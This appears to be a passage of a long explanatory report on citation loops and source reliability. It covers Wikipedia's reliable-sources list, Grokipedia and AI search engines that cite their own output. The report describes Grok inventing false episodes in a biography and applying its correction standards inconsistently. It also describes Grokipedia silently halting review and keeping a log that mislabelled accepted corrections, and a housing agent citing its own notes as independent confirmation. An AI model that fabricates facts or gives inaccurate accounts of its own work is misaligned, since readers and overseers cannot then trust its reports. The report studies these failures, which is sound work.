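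By then the nickname had also become partly true, because people were calling coatis Brazilian aardvarks. An invented income limit can't come true this way. The grant programme will keep using its limit of 90,000 dollars, however many websites repeat the figure of 80,000.

### How citations built a medical fact

Specialists can do something similar in journals that Wikipedia would accept. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres abnormally produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this view, many as likely or established fact.

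Greenberg searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for every English-language article that addressed the claim. He found 242 papers, with 675 citations among them about the claim. He sorted the papers by whether they contained relevant experimental data and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the information extracted from 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. Greenberg then calculated which papers had the most authority from the pattern of links between them, using a method similar to PageRank.

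The ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim, but only four had data on it, and all four came from one laboratory. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

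The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to experimental data, and the six critical papers received the other 6%. Dislike of a rival laboratory doesn't explain the gap, since the group that wrote the four supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data.

Most of the remaining effect came from review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of references that lead from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C by way of B. Paths multiply faster than citations. If three new papers each cite the same three reviews, and each review cites the same three laboratory papers, there are 18 citations and 45 paths. If three more papers each cite the three new ones, there are 27 citations and 162 paths, though no one has run a new experiment.

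In the real network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. There were 21 critical citations and 28 critical paths. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, so a reader following citations from almost anywhere in the network would go through those reviews to the same few experiments.

Later papers also cited some hypotheses as if they were findings. One was the idea that beta amyloid builds up before other damage. Of the 37 citations for this idea, nine were to papers that did not address the order of events. Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, and eight contained selective citation or invented support. He had requested 27, so the share among all proposals could be quite different.

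Greenberg simulated what would have happened if authors who cited the supportive evidence had also cited the comparable critical evidence. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too, so the apparent agreement had depended on authors leaving out critical evidence. He did no experiments on whether the claim itself was true.

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two figures much more familiar than the rare-disease claim, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of its fresh water. They collected 3,693 documents and found that about 80% of citation paths for the crop figure, and about 60% for the water figure, ended in a document that had no data or didn't contain the number. Available data would support anything from 18% to 50% for crops (judging by wheat and maize)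 and from 45% to 90% for water.

People cited Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, most often for both. For irrigated grain it covers 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and many of its values have not changed since 1995. Under Wikipedia's rules, a UN agency would look like an excellent source. Grading publishers is a good way to keep out fabricated news, but a careful publisher can still pass on a number that nobody has checked in thirty years.

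### Who runs the list, and does it lean left?

American conservatives have objected to the list for years, and more loudly since 2025. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, calls it a blacklist of right-leaning outlets. In *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, published on the group's site, Olohan (2025) accused Wales of playing down the blacklist while admitting that Wikipedia relies on legacy media.

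In October 2026, *EXCLUSIVE REPORT* (Hoft, 2026) quantified the complaint, reporting that Wikipedia allows 37 of 75 left-leaning outlets as sources and only 2 of 75 right-leaning ones. Hoft has a stake in the result because he runs The Gateway Pundit, which Wikipedia editors deprecated in 2019 for publishing hoaxes and conspiracy theories. He also chose the outlets. Wikipedia's list gives its top grade to *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Times*, which all have conservative-leaning opinion pages. Since Hoft counted only two allowed right-leaning outlets, his right-leaning group must leave out at least one of these three.

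Some gap would probably remain even after a generous allowance for the choice of outlets. Editors may be marking outlets down for their politics, or the right-leaning outlets in his sample may print more falsehoods, or both. Counting grades can't separate these explanations. To do that, someone would have to draw random factual claims from outlets on both sides, remove the outlets' names and give the claims to fact-checkers of mixed politics. Defenders of the list point out that left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone are deprecated too. That rules out a blanket exemption for the left, but it is only weak evidence that both sides face the same threshold.

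The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that by grading sources, Wikipedia took sides on contested subjects and became firmly opposed to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, with a perceived liberal bent in American politics. Editors who were more sympathetic to fringe views, among whom he included supporters of conservatism, became unhappy and many left. This is a feedback loop, because a decision about sources changes which editors stay, and those who stay make the next decision. Steinsson thought this improved the encyclopedia, and on pseudoscience he is surely right. But the same process would also drive out people who were right about something, and later discussions would look more harmonious because they had left.

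The ratings can also reinforce themselves through citations. In 2024 editors deprecated The Cradle, a magazine about the Middle East, for publishing conspiracy theories and often citing other deprecated sources as it did so. The sources an outlet cites are evidence of its reliability, but judging it by them means that a mistaken rating for one outlet can count against another that cites it.

The other accusation is that a handful of people control the list. In 2024 the writer Ashley Rindsberg described it as the work of a single influential editor. Big decisions, at least, involve more people. That year, 120 editors spent two months assessing the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and generally reliable on other topics, including extremism in the United States. The ADL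 condemned the decision, and more than 40 Jewish organizations criticized it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions, so the ADL had no higher authority to appeal to.

A hundred editors can still be a narrow group. Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, studied the most active editors of 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects. The editor publicly identified as female in 14.2% of 800 observations and, according to the available data, was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan in 67.9%. Arguments over sources and dominance by small groups were both more common on the controversial articles. The study covers articles and doesn't directly measure who decides the grades, though presumably much the same people are involved in both.

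Editors of other language editions make their own decisions, which can differ sharply. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, some of which English Wikipedia deprecates. This suggests that reliability ratings depend partly on editors' judgment.

### Text and sources written by AI

Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-written text within four months. The guideline of November 24, 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), only barred editors from generating new articles from scratch with large language models. On March 20, 2026, editors replaced it with Wikipedia's current guideline on writing articles with large language models, which prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors can ask a model to suggest small improvements to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They can also use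 a model to translate an article from another language if they know that language well enough to check the result.

Quartz reported the result as 40 to 2, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, noted that many editors had seen the earlier rule as a placeholder. Editors made the change partly because AI-written text often breaks Wikipedia's core policies. According to the guideline, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), even a light rewrite can change a sentence so that its footnote no longer supports it. Another reason is that a model can produce an article in a minute that a volunteer may then need an evening to check. Wales also defended keeping AI out of direct editing, saying in June that newer models made things up less often but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't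 let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell from reading a paragraph how it was written. The guideline warns reviewers not to act on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot. Checking the footnotes is safer. Text they don't support has to be removed, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

Editors discuss AI-written sources on the same noticeboard as any other source. The best-known case is CNET, a technology news site whose owner, Red Ventures, had it publish AI-generated articles that contained many errors. Editors lowered its grade in February 2023, and the list now grades CNET by period: generally reliable up to October 2020, when Red Ventures bought it, no consensus for the next two years, and generally unreliable from November 2022. An article from 2015 therefore still counts as generally reliable,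 which it would not if the whole site had a single lowered grade. Editors have also deprecated Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI model.

### What an agent could copy, and what it couldn't

The housing agent's reasons for its two ratings were mostly about how easy each page was to use. A Wikipedia editor would ask which facts on the blog had turned out to be right. The agent hadn't checked any claims, and the clerk would have seen this quickly if the agent had been required to list the claims it had checked and what it had checked them against.

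The agent also graded both sources while using them to answer a question, so the grades depended on a wrong answer. In a Wikipedia RfC, editors usually review a source's whole record, and their grade then applies to future disputes. The housing office could similarly check each source against 20 figures that the programme has confirmed by phone. If the blog gets 12 right and the programme page gets all 20, the agent has a reason to prefer the programme page regardless of how easy it is to read. The office would need to repeat the test each year, when the limits change, and date each grade as Wikipedia's editors did with CNET.

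Wikipedia almost never throws away the evidence behind a decision. Old discussions stay in public archives, and a later editor can argue that they reached the wrong result. The housing agent could likewise keep a low-scoring record, with the grade, date and reason attached, but leave it out of ordinary retrieval. The edit filter is also worth copying. An agent could have to log why nothing better is available before it relies on a low-graded source.

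Wikipedia's ban on citing itself may be its most useful rule for agents, and it is simple to apply. An agent could use its own notes to find a source but never to support a claim. That would have ruled out the housing agent's "limit confirmed in two places". The rule would not catch a case like the Brazilian aardvark, where the claim comes back through an outside website with no trace of its origin. To catch such cases, the agent would have to log the date it first published or stored a claim and distrust support that appeared only afterwards.

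The debate itself is much harder to copy. The ADL decision took two months, while an agent may choose several hundred sources in an afternoon. Wikipedia's discussions are also useful because the participants know different things and want different outcomes. One of the 200 people arguing about archive.today examined its saved pages closely enough to notice the changed name. Copies of one model could easily play the two sides and the closer, and the transcript might look a lot like an RfC, but the copies would lack that variety. Giving each one a different set of documents to search would help somewhat.

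Wikipedia's editors also have limited time, so they focus on the sources that come up repeatedly. The housing office could similarly have a clerk review the ten sources behind most of the agent's answers, which might take a morning. The agent alone would still decide whether to trust the other sources it consults.

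## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia whose sources are chosen by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, as an alternative to Wikipedia. Grok, the language model that also runs the chatbot on Musk's social network X, does the work that volunteers do on Wikipedia. It writes the articles, chooses their sources and decides whether to accept readers' corrections. Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by mid-January.

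Musk objects to Wikipedia largely because of the sources its editors trust. He has called it an "extension of legacy media propaganda", which implies that an encyclopedia built on established newspapers will inherit their slant. Jimmy Wales has called Musk's claims about Wikipedia "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. As a remedy, Musk said he had asked xAI to have Grok go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research the rest of the public internet, correct mistakes and add context, as EDMO's *Elon Musk’s latest move* reports. Grokipedia's articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok".

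xAI has disclosed little about how this works. It has not published Grok's instructions for choosing sources, a list of sites that Grok prefers or avoids, or the contents of Grok's training data. It is also unclear how much Musk can affect individual decisions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), which reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

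The journalist Jason Koebler noticed stray text in some articles, such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which suggests that Grok had a rule against citing Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors don't cite Wikipedia either, but Grok was also copying from it. At launch, Grokipedia's article on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996", without crediting Wikipedia.

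### Which sources Grokipedia uses

In *What did Elon change?*, Cornell Tech researchers Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia within three days of its launch. They compared 883,858 articles with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. They rated the sources using Wikipedia's own perennial sources list, which covers 880 web domains, and a published set of scores from 0 to 1 that combines several expert ratings of news sites.

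| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with an expert score of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The difference in the third row is ninefold partly because Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations in total, which gave each article more chances to include a blacklisted source. Per citation, blacklisted sources were a little under four times as common. The gap was wider where Grok had done more of the writing. About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Among the rest, 11.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles.

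Wikipedia's list is an awkward yardstick for a site whose founder rejects the judgments behind it. A low score may only show that Grok disagrees with Wikipedia's editors, as Musk intended. The expert scores point the same way, which helps, although Musk might well distrust those experts too. Neither scheme rates most of the citations on either site. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organization behind Wikipedia, but did this study independently.)

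The dispute matters less for the least reliable sources. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are a tiny share of Grokipedia's roughly 40 million citations, but its article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths around the Clintons, cited InfoWars twice without any warning about its reliability.

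A later study, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026), avoids the argument over quality by sorting sources by type. It compared 1,000 pairs of articles on Wikipedia's most-edited topics, collected in September 2026. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, so Musk is right that Wikipedia relies heavily on the press. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations but only about 10% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share of user-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. These figures don't measure quality, since an expert's blog can be more accurate than a newspaper, but they show that Grok has mostly not replaced journalism with scholarship.

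Triedman and Mantzarlis seemed to find the opposite, counting 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. The most likely explanation is that Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, which aren't counted as academic domains. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had an AI model classify the cited work itself, and about a tenth of Wikipedia's citations linked to books on those two sites. Their method is better for this question, though differences in samples and dates may explain some of the disagreement.

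The study also found that Grokipedia's citations rise almost linearly with article length, by about 21 per 1,000 words. Wikipedia averages 34 per 1,000 words and varies far more between articles, presumably because human editors add more footnotes where somebody has challenged a claim. Grok's steady rate suggests that it is filling a quota, though the study can't show the cause.

### What the footnotes support

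Grokipedia can cite a respectable source that doesn't contain the claim. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found that Grok had copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021. The footnote linked to a ranking of indie rock songs published in 2017, when he was still alive. Someone who checked only the footnote's domain would miss this error because finding it requires opening the page.

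Other errors come from sources that Grok represented correctly. Harrison's *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* gives the example of Steven Pruitt, the most prolific editor of English Wikipedia. Because he hadn't updated his LinkedIn profile, Grokipedia listed him at a job he had left more than a year earlier, an error he could have corrected in one line if asked. In *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has become one of its critics, traced several inaccuracies to bad sources that Grok had failed to question. He suggested that Grok list the points it is unsure of and put them to people who know the subject.

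Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X. One supports a sentence about how the government of Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, handled a food contamination scandal. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt", and Grok's answer ended with a note that some of the material was speculative, which the article leaves out. The sentence may still be true, since Grok may have had a good source, but the footnote gives the reader no evidence beyond Grok's answer. The researchers call this "LLM auto-citogenesis", after citogenesis, the loop that once spread the Brazilian aardvark.

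Drawing on a wide range of sources also has advantages. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, or about one every 175 words. Grok seemed to have invented only seven of them. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002. Wikipedia's 700-word article about Adair had no errors, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events, and it contained no criticism of his work. He concluded that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and that Grokipedia adds context, and sometimes balance, that Wikipedia lacks. Adair is well placed to check articles about himself, but they are a small sample.

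Critics of Wikipedia see other improvements. Despite its title, UnHerd's *Grokipedia is another form of online disinformation* credits Grokipedia for not beginning its article on the Covid-19 lab-leak theory by calling it a conspiracy theory.

### Asking Grok for a correction

A reader who spots an error can highlight the passage, describe the change and supply sources. Grok then accepts or rejects the request and gives reasons. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes what happened when a reader tried this on behalf of Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter who had written a blog post about episodes Grok invented in his entry. For example, the entry said that a *National Review* article of August 4, 2020, accused him of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in his own article of July 30, but neither article existed.

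The reader sent Grok the blog post and asked it to fix whatever was wrong. Grok refused, saying that the request was too vague and that the post was self-published by the subject of the article, who might have a motive to counter criticism. The reader asked again about that single episode only, and added a Justice Department press release showing that the plea agreement dated from August 19. This time Grok deleted the passage and described the blog post as reliable because it "originates from the subject of the article".

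The second request was specific and included an official document, so it deserved a better reception. But the post still had the same author, and Grok was inconsistent in counting that against the post once and in its favour the other time. Grok was also wrong to put the burden of proof on Savage. Newspapers don't report that an article was never written, so Savage needed a lucky conflict of dates to disprove the claim. On Wikipedia, an editor who wants to keep a claim has to produce the source, so a citation to a nonexistent article would have failed at once. Savage later persuaded Grok to fix or delete most of the other inventions.

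CJR reported in February 2026 that Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggested edits, apparently drawing on news and trending topics on X, and then deciding which to accept. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Grok rejects some of its own suggestions, but it may miss the same things when reviewing an edit as it did when proposing it. On January 31, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times.

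DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggested edit for more than three months after late April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the freeze and found no changes to the text. xAI did not explain the freeze. A flood of poor suggestions is an unlikely cause, because Grok had previously approved 76.5% of factual corrections, with a typical wait of about three minutes.

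The log of earlier decisions had also become unreliable. After Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia on March 14, the software could no longer find many of the passages readers had highlighted, and it relabelled some accepted corrections as rejected. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, the log now showed nine of ten accepted edits as rejected, although the article seemed to include their contents. Anyone using the log to measure how well Grok handles corrections would get the wrong result.

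Grok began rechecking some articles and processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In November, Adair still found that articles were often out of date.

### From Grokipedia into other AI systems

In January 2026 *The Guardian* tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that ChatGPT used Grokipedia as a source. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, it did so on topics including the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and Richard Evans, a British historian who was an expert witness in a libel case brought by a Holocaust denier. Evans had found several false statements about his career in Grokipedia when it launched.

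Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* reports that ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on better-known controversies, such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or claims about HIV and AIDS. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. ChatGPT may cite Grokipedia when its search returns little else, which would explain the pattern, but readers are least likely to notice a mistake on obscure questions.

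*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and about 24.9 million of Wikipedia. People usually quote these figures, including DiResta and Robertson. They were published on March 3 by Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for tracking websites' visibility. Ahrefs counted citations in its own collection of AI prompts and answers, so the totals depend on which questions it collected and don't show how many people saw the answers.

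Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia but an estimated 1,615 times as much search traffic, so relative to traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often. Most of the citations to Grokipedia came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The count predates the April freeze, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems kept citing articles that nobody was correcting.

A false claim could now travel in a circle. Suppose someone on X asks Grok about the heat-pump grant, and Grok repeats the installer's figure of 80,000 dollars. Grokipedia cites the shared conversation, and another company's chatbot cites Grokipedia. A local website copies the chatbot's answer, and Grok finds the website when it next checks the article. Researchers have observed parts of such a route:

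| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Grok's chat answers become sources for Grokipedia | Observed: 1,050 citations at launch |
| Other companies' AI systems cite Grokipedia | Observed: *The Guardian*'s tests and Ahrefs's count |
| Text based on those systems' answers becomes a source for Grokipedia | Possible, but these studies did not trace it |
| Grok's chatbot relies on Grokipedia in its answers | Possible, but these studies did not test it |
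| Developers train new models on Grokipedia | Possible: DiResta raises it as a question in an interview with Lawfare |

None of these studies followed a single false claim all the way round.

Grokipedia also seems to affect what people write. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more human editing. The increase was larger where the two versions differed more. This suggests that at least some of Grokipedia's influence comes through human editors, who can check the cited sources.

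## AI search engines that cite pages written by AI

Search engines such as ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes cite web pages written by AI models, including the search engine's own model. A self-authored reference is a page that a model wrote from its own earlier answer and later retrieves. The housing office would create one if it posted its agent's answers online as an FAQ and the agent later found that FAQ in a search.

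The studies of Grokipedia covered only parts of this loop. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated the whole loop.

### A model that reads its own articles

One of Druck and Smith's questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a site where people broadcast live video, mostly of themselves playing games.) The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 six web pages and asked it the question ten times. All ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. The researchers then had the model expand one of its answers into an online article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and asked the question ten more times. They kept repeating these steps, and by the fifth round all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. All of them included xQc, and none included Ninja, whom many of the early answers had named.

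Much of this was luck. Half of the first answers named xQc, so the first article had roughly a 50% chance of naming him, and that article then influenced all ten answers in the next round. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained in the answers each time.

Druck and Smith then tested 1,019 questions, none with a single right answer. Most asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The starting pages were ones that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round the model answered the question ten times, then expanded one or more of those answers into articles, with instructions not to change their content. They removed the web addresses and shuffled the pages every round, so a site's reputation or a page's position in the list couldn't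 explain the results.

The simulation had three versions. A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named the same things. An advice question counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round and at the end, for the version of GPT-5.2 that ChatGPT used at the time.

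| Version | What happens each round | Comparison questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | New articles replace every page | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace one | One new article replaces one original page | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | One new article joins a growing pool, and a search picks the ten most relevant passages | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

The search version is the most realistic, because the original pages stay in the pool and compete with the new ones. More than half of the 1,528 runs came from a larger test of this version. In one part of that test, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. Of all the runs, 79.6% ended in collapse. Runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also collapsed, though somewhat less often with Gemini.

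The researchers also ran a control without adding any self-authored pages. The answers varied from round to round, as a model's answers normally do, but didn't collapse. This shows that asking a model the same question repeatedly isn't enough to narrow its answers.

### Why one page is enough

The replace-all version assumes that a model's own articles replace all other sources at once, which is unlikely on the real web. In the replace-one version, 22.8% of comparison questions had already collapsed after one round, when just one of the five to ten references was written by the model. Replacing every page raised the figure only to 28.7%.

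In that round, the model cited 38.9% of the pages it had written itself, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% of those classed as human-written. So the model cited its own pages far more often because they came from its own answers, and AI authorship in general made little difference.

Differences in quality don't seem to fully explain why the model cited self-authored pages more often. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored pages scored higher on most of them, especially on answering the question directly, and tied with the originals on accuracy. But among the 193 pages with full marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model cited 38.2% of the self-authored pages and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship added about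 26 percentage points to a page's chance of being cited.

This is good evidence that quality, at least as the model scores it, doesn't explain the whole gap. It is weaker evidence that the model recognizes and prefers its own writing, the interpretation Druck and Smith lean towards. They cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models favour their own text when they act as judges. But a self-authored page also contains the answer the model had just given to the same question from nearly the same sources, so the model may cite the page because it agrees with it. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate style from content. They suggest adding a page in the model's style that gives a different answer, or testing whether one model over-cites another's articles.

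Rewording the page might remove its advantage if the cause is style, but not if the cause is agreement. In that case, a person who restated the housing agent's answer in their own words in a newsletter would create a page with the same advantage.

The narrowing also speeds up because answers don't mention items in proportion to how many references mention them. For questions with ten references, an item generally appeared in more answers than references, and the number of answers naming it levelled off once about five references did. An item with moderate support therefore ends up in almost every answer, and the articles made from those answers give it more support still. Items that few answers mention lose support. Even items that all ten first answers named dropped out about 7–10% of the time. In a run on the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* went from ten answers out of ten to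 none.

### Losing variety and losing accuracy

A list of streamers that no longer varies is narrower than before, but not necessarily wrong. Druck and Smith measured variety and left out factual questions because they expected the answers to those to agree from the start, as factual answers should. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* makes the same point in the models' defence: nobody wants ten different answers about who won the Super Bowl or when a shop closes.

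The heat-pump grant shows why some factual questions are less safe. It has one correct income limit, but web pages give different figures. Suppose a model gives the right figure in seven answers out of ten and the wrong figure in the other three. Somebody publishes one of those answers, picked at random, and the model then follows that page every time. The page has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case every later answer is wrong too. Average accuracy over many such questions is still 70%.

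Users still lose a useful warning. Before the collapse, a resident who asked twice would have got two different figures 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Afterwards, the two answers always match, whether they are right or wrong. The simple version of the calculation assumes that the answer that prevails is random. If answers instead shift towards whatever most pages say, accuracy could rise on questions where most pages are right and fall on questions where most have copied the same mistake.

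Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, treat the two losses as successive stages. AI-generated pages first come to dominate search results, which then draw on fewer kinds of source. Low-quality or hostile pages enter the results afterwards. In their experiments with deliberately harmful pages, a standard keyword-matching ranker let through about 19% of the harmful content, and rankers built on language models suppressed more of it. A better ranker can therefore protect accuracy, but it is less clear whether it protects variety, especially if the ranker is a language model that gives high scores to pages like its own. In Druck and Smith's search version, even a standard retrieval tool picked self-authored pages more often than chance.

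Less variety in the answers also does harm when a question has no right answer. Restaurants and software firms that drop out of the answers lose customers, and users don't learn that the alternatives exist. Axios also describes a Wharton study by Nave, Terwiesch and Meincke in which people who used ChatGPT as a research partner individually came up with stronger ideas, but groups of them converged on similar ones.

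The simulations leave out much of the real web, most importantly new pages written by people. In reality, a journalist might write about a rising streamer next month, and the model could pick up the name. Druck and Smith left such pages out because they would have had to guess how fast people and AI systems each publish. They also ran most questions only once, didn't test instructions designed to prevent collapse, and didn't let the model decide when to search again. Their other choices mostly slowed the collapse. For example, they fed answers back in as full articles, and in early trials the collapse had happened faster when answers were fed back unchanged.

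Both researchers work for Graphite, a firm that advises companies on how to appear in AI answers. Companies that fear dropping out of those answers are likely customers. The researchers have released the raw data, so others can check their results. The experiment is convincing about what happens when a model keeps finding its own articles and little else changes, but it doesn't show how often those conditions occur.

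### How much AI text the search engines already cite

Druck and Smith ran the references ChatGPT gave for their questions through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The share was higher for comparison questions (45.8% in June) than for advice questions (27.5%).

These figures depend on a detector that makes mistakes. Pew Research Center, which has used a similar tool on web pages, notes that detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa, though patterns emerge in large collections. Druck and Smith's margin of error of about one percentage point covers only sampling error, not the detector's mistakes.

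If a detector misses 10% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a reading of 38.9% means that the true share of AI pages is about 40%. If it wrongly flags 20% of human pages instead, the true share is only 27%. In both cases the true share rises by about five points between January and June, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same. They might not, because newer models may be harder to detect and people may pick up phrases from chatbots, but the rise is still better supported than the estimate for either month.

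The results also depend heavily on what counts as AI-written. Druck and Smith included pages that GPTZero labelled "mixed", so their total could include an article that a journalist wrote and then polished with a chatbot. Pew's detector scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew counted any page scoring 0.2 or higher as showing meaningful signs of AI writing or editing.

The questions came largely from search terms and from lists of products, places and brands, which marketers write about constantly. The share of AI-generated references could be much lower for, say, medical or legal questions. AI-generated pages also aren't necessarily self-authored. ChatGPT may cite a restaurant page written by another company's model, and Druck and Smith couldn't tell which of the references, if any, were self-authored. Their main result doesn't rely on the detector, because they made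 the self-authored pages themselves.

Some products turn answers directly into web pages. The Decoder's *AI spam is easier than ever with Perplexity Pages* describes a Perplexity tool that lets users convert a search into a public article, which Google can list. According to a post quoted by Search Engine Journal, Perplexity also automatically creates a page for every trending news topic, and those pages have appeared in Google's results too. Any AI system that searches the web, including Perplexity, could find them there.

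### Pages written to be cited

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means writing and placing pages so that AI systems will cite them or recommend a product. It grew out of search engine optimization, which has included tricks such as hidden keywords and link farms. Axios reports that companies promote their products in rankings on their own websites, and that some pay Reddit users to mention them.

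AI search engines seem to cite lists often. When Overthink Group, a marketing firm, asked AI systems about niche business software, 70.8% of the citations led to pages with "best", "top" or a similar word in the title. Nearly half had both such a word and the year. These figures explain why marketers keep writing such titles, but they don't prove that the titles attract citations, because a question about the best software will naturally bring up pages with "best" in the title.

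Druck and Smith's quality scores suggest that a marketer would also aim for a direct answer, relevance, thoroughness and organization. Self-authored pages beat the originals on all four, most clearly on giving a direct answer, but not on accuracy. A writer can supply these qualities without checking any facts. The heat-pump installer could title his page "Heat-pump grant income limit: do you qualify?", give a figure in the first line and follow it with a tidy list of conditions. The grant programme's own page, with the correct limit deep in a table, would look worse on all four.

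He could also copy the model more directly. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, recalled an article about a firm that collects the questions its client's customers are likely to ask, puts them to the major chatbots, measures how far the client's page differs from the answers, and rewrites the page to match them more closely. This is one person's memory of an article, but the method makes commercial sense if models favour pages that match their own answers. It would also deliberately produce something close to a self-authored reference.

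Two reports published on September 2, 2026, tried to measure the results on Perplexity, and The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes both. In one, a group called Trellner Research asked two of Perplexity's models for the top five products in each of 380 software categories. It reported that three linked websites had generated 215,128 "best software" pages and that together they were the third-largest source of evidence for the recommendations. The 215,128 figure counts the pages that exist, not the pages Perplexity cited.

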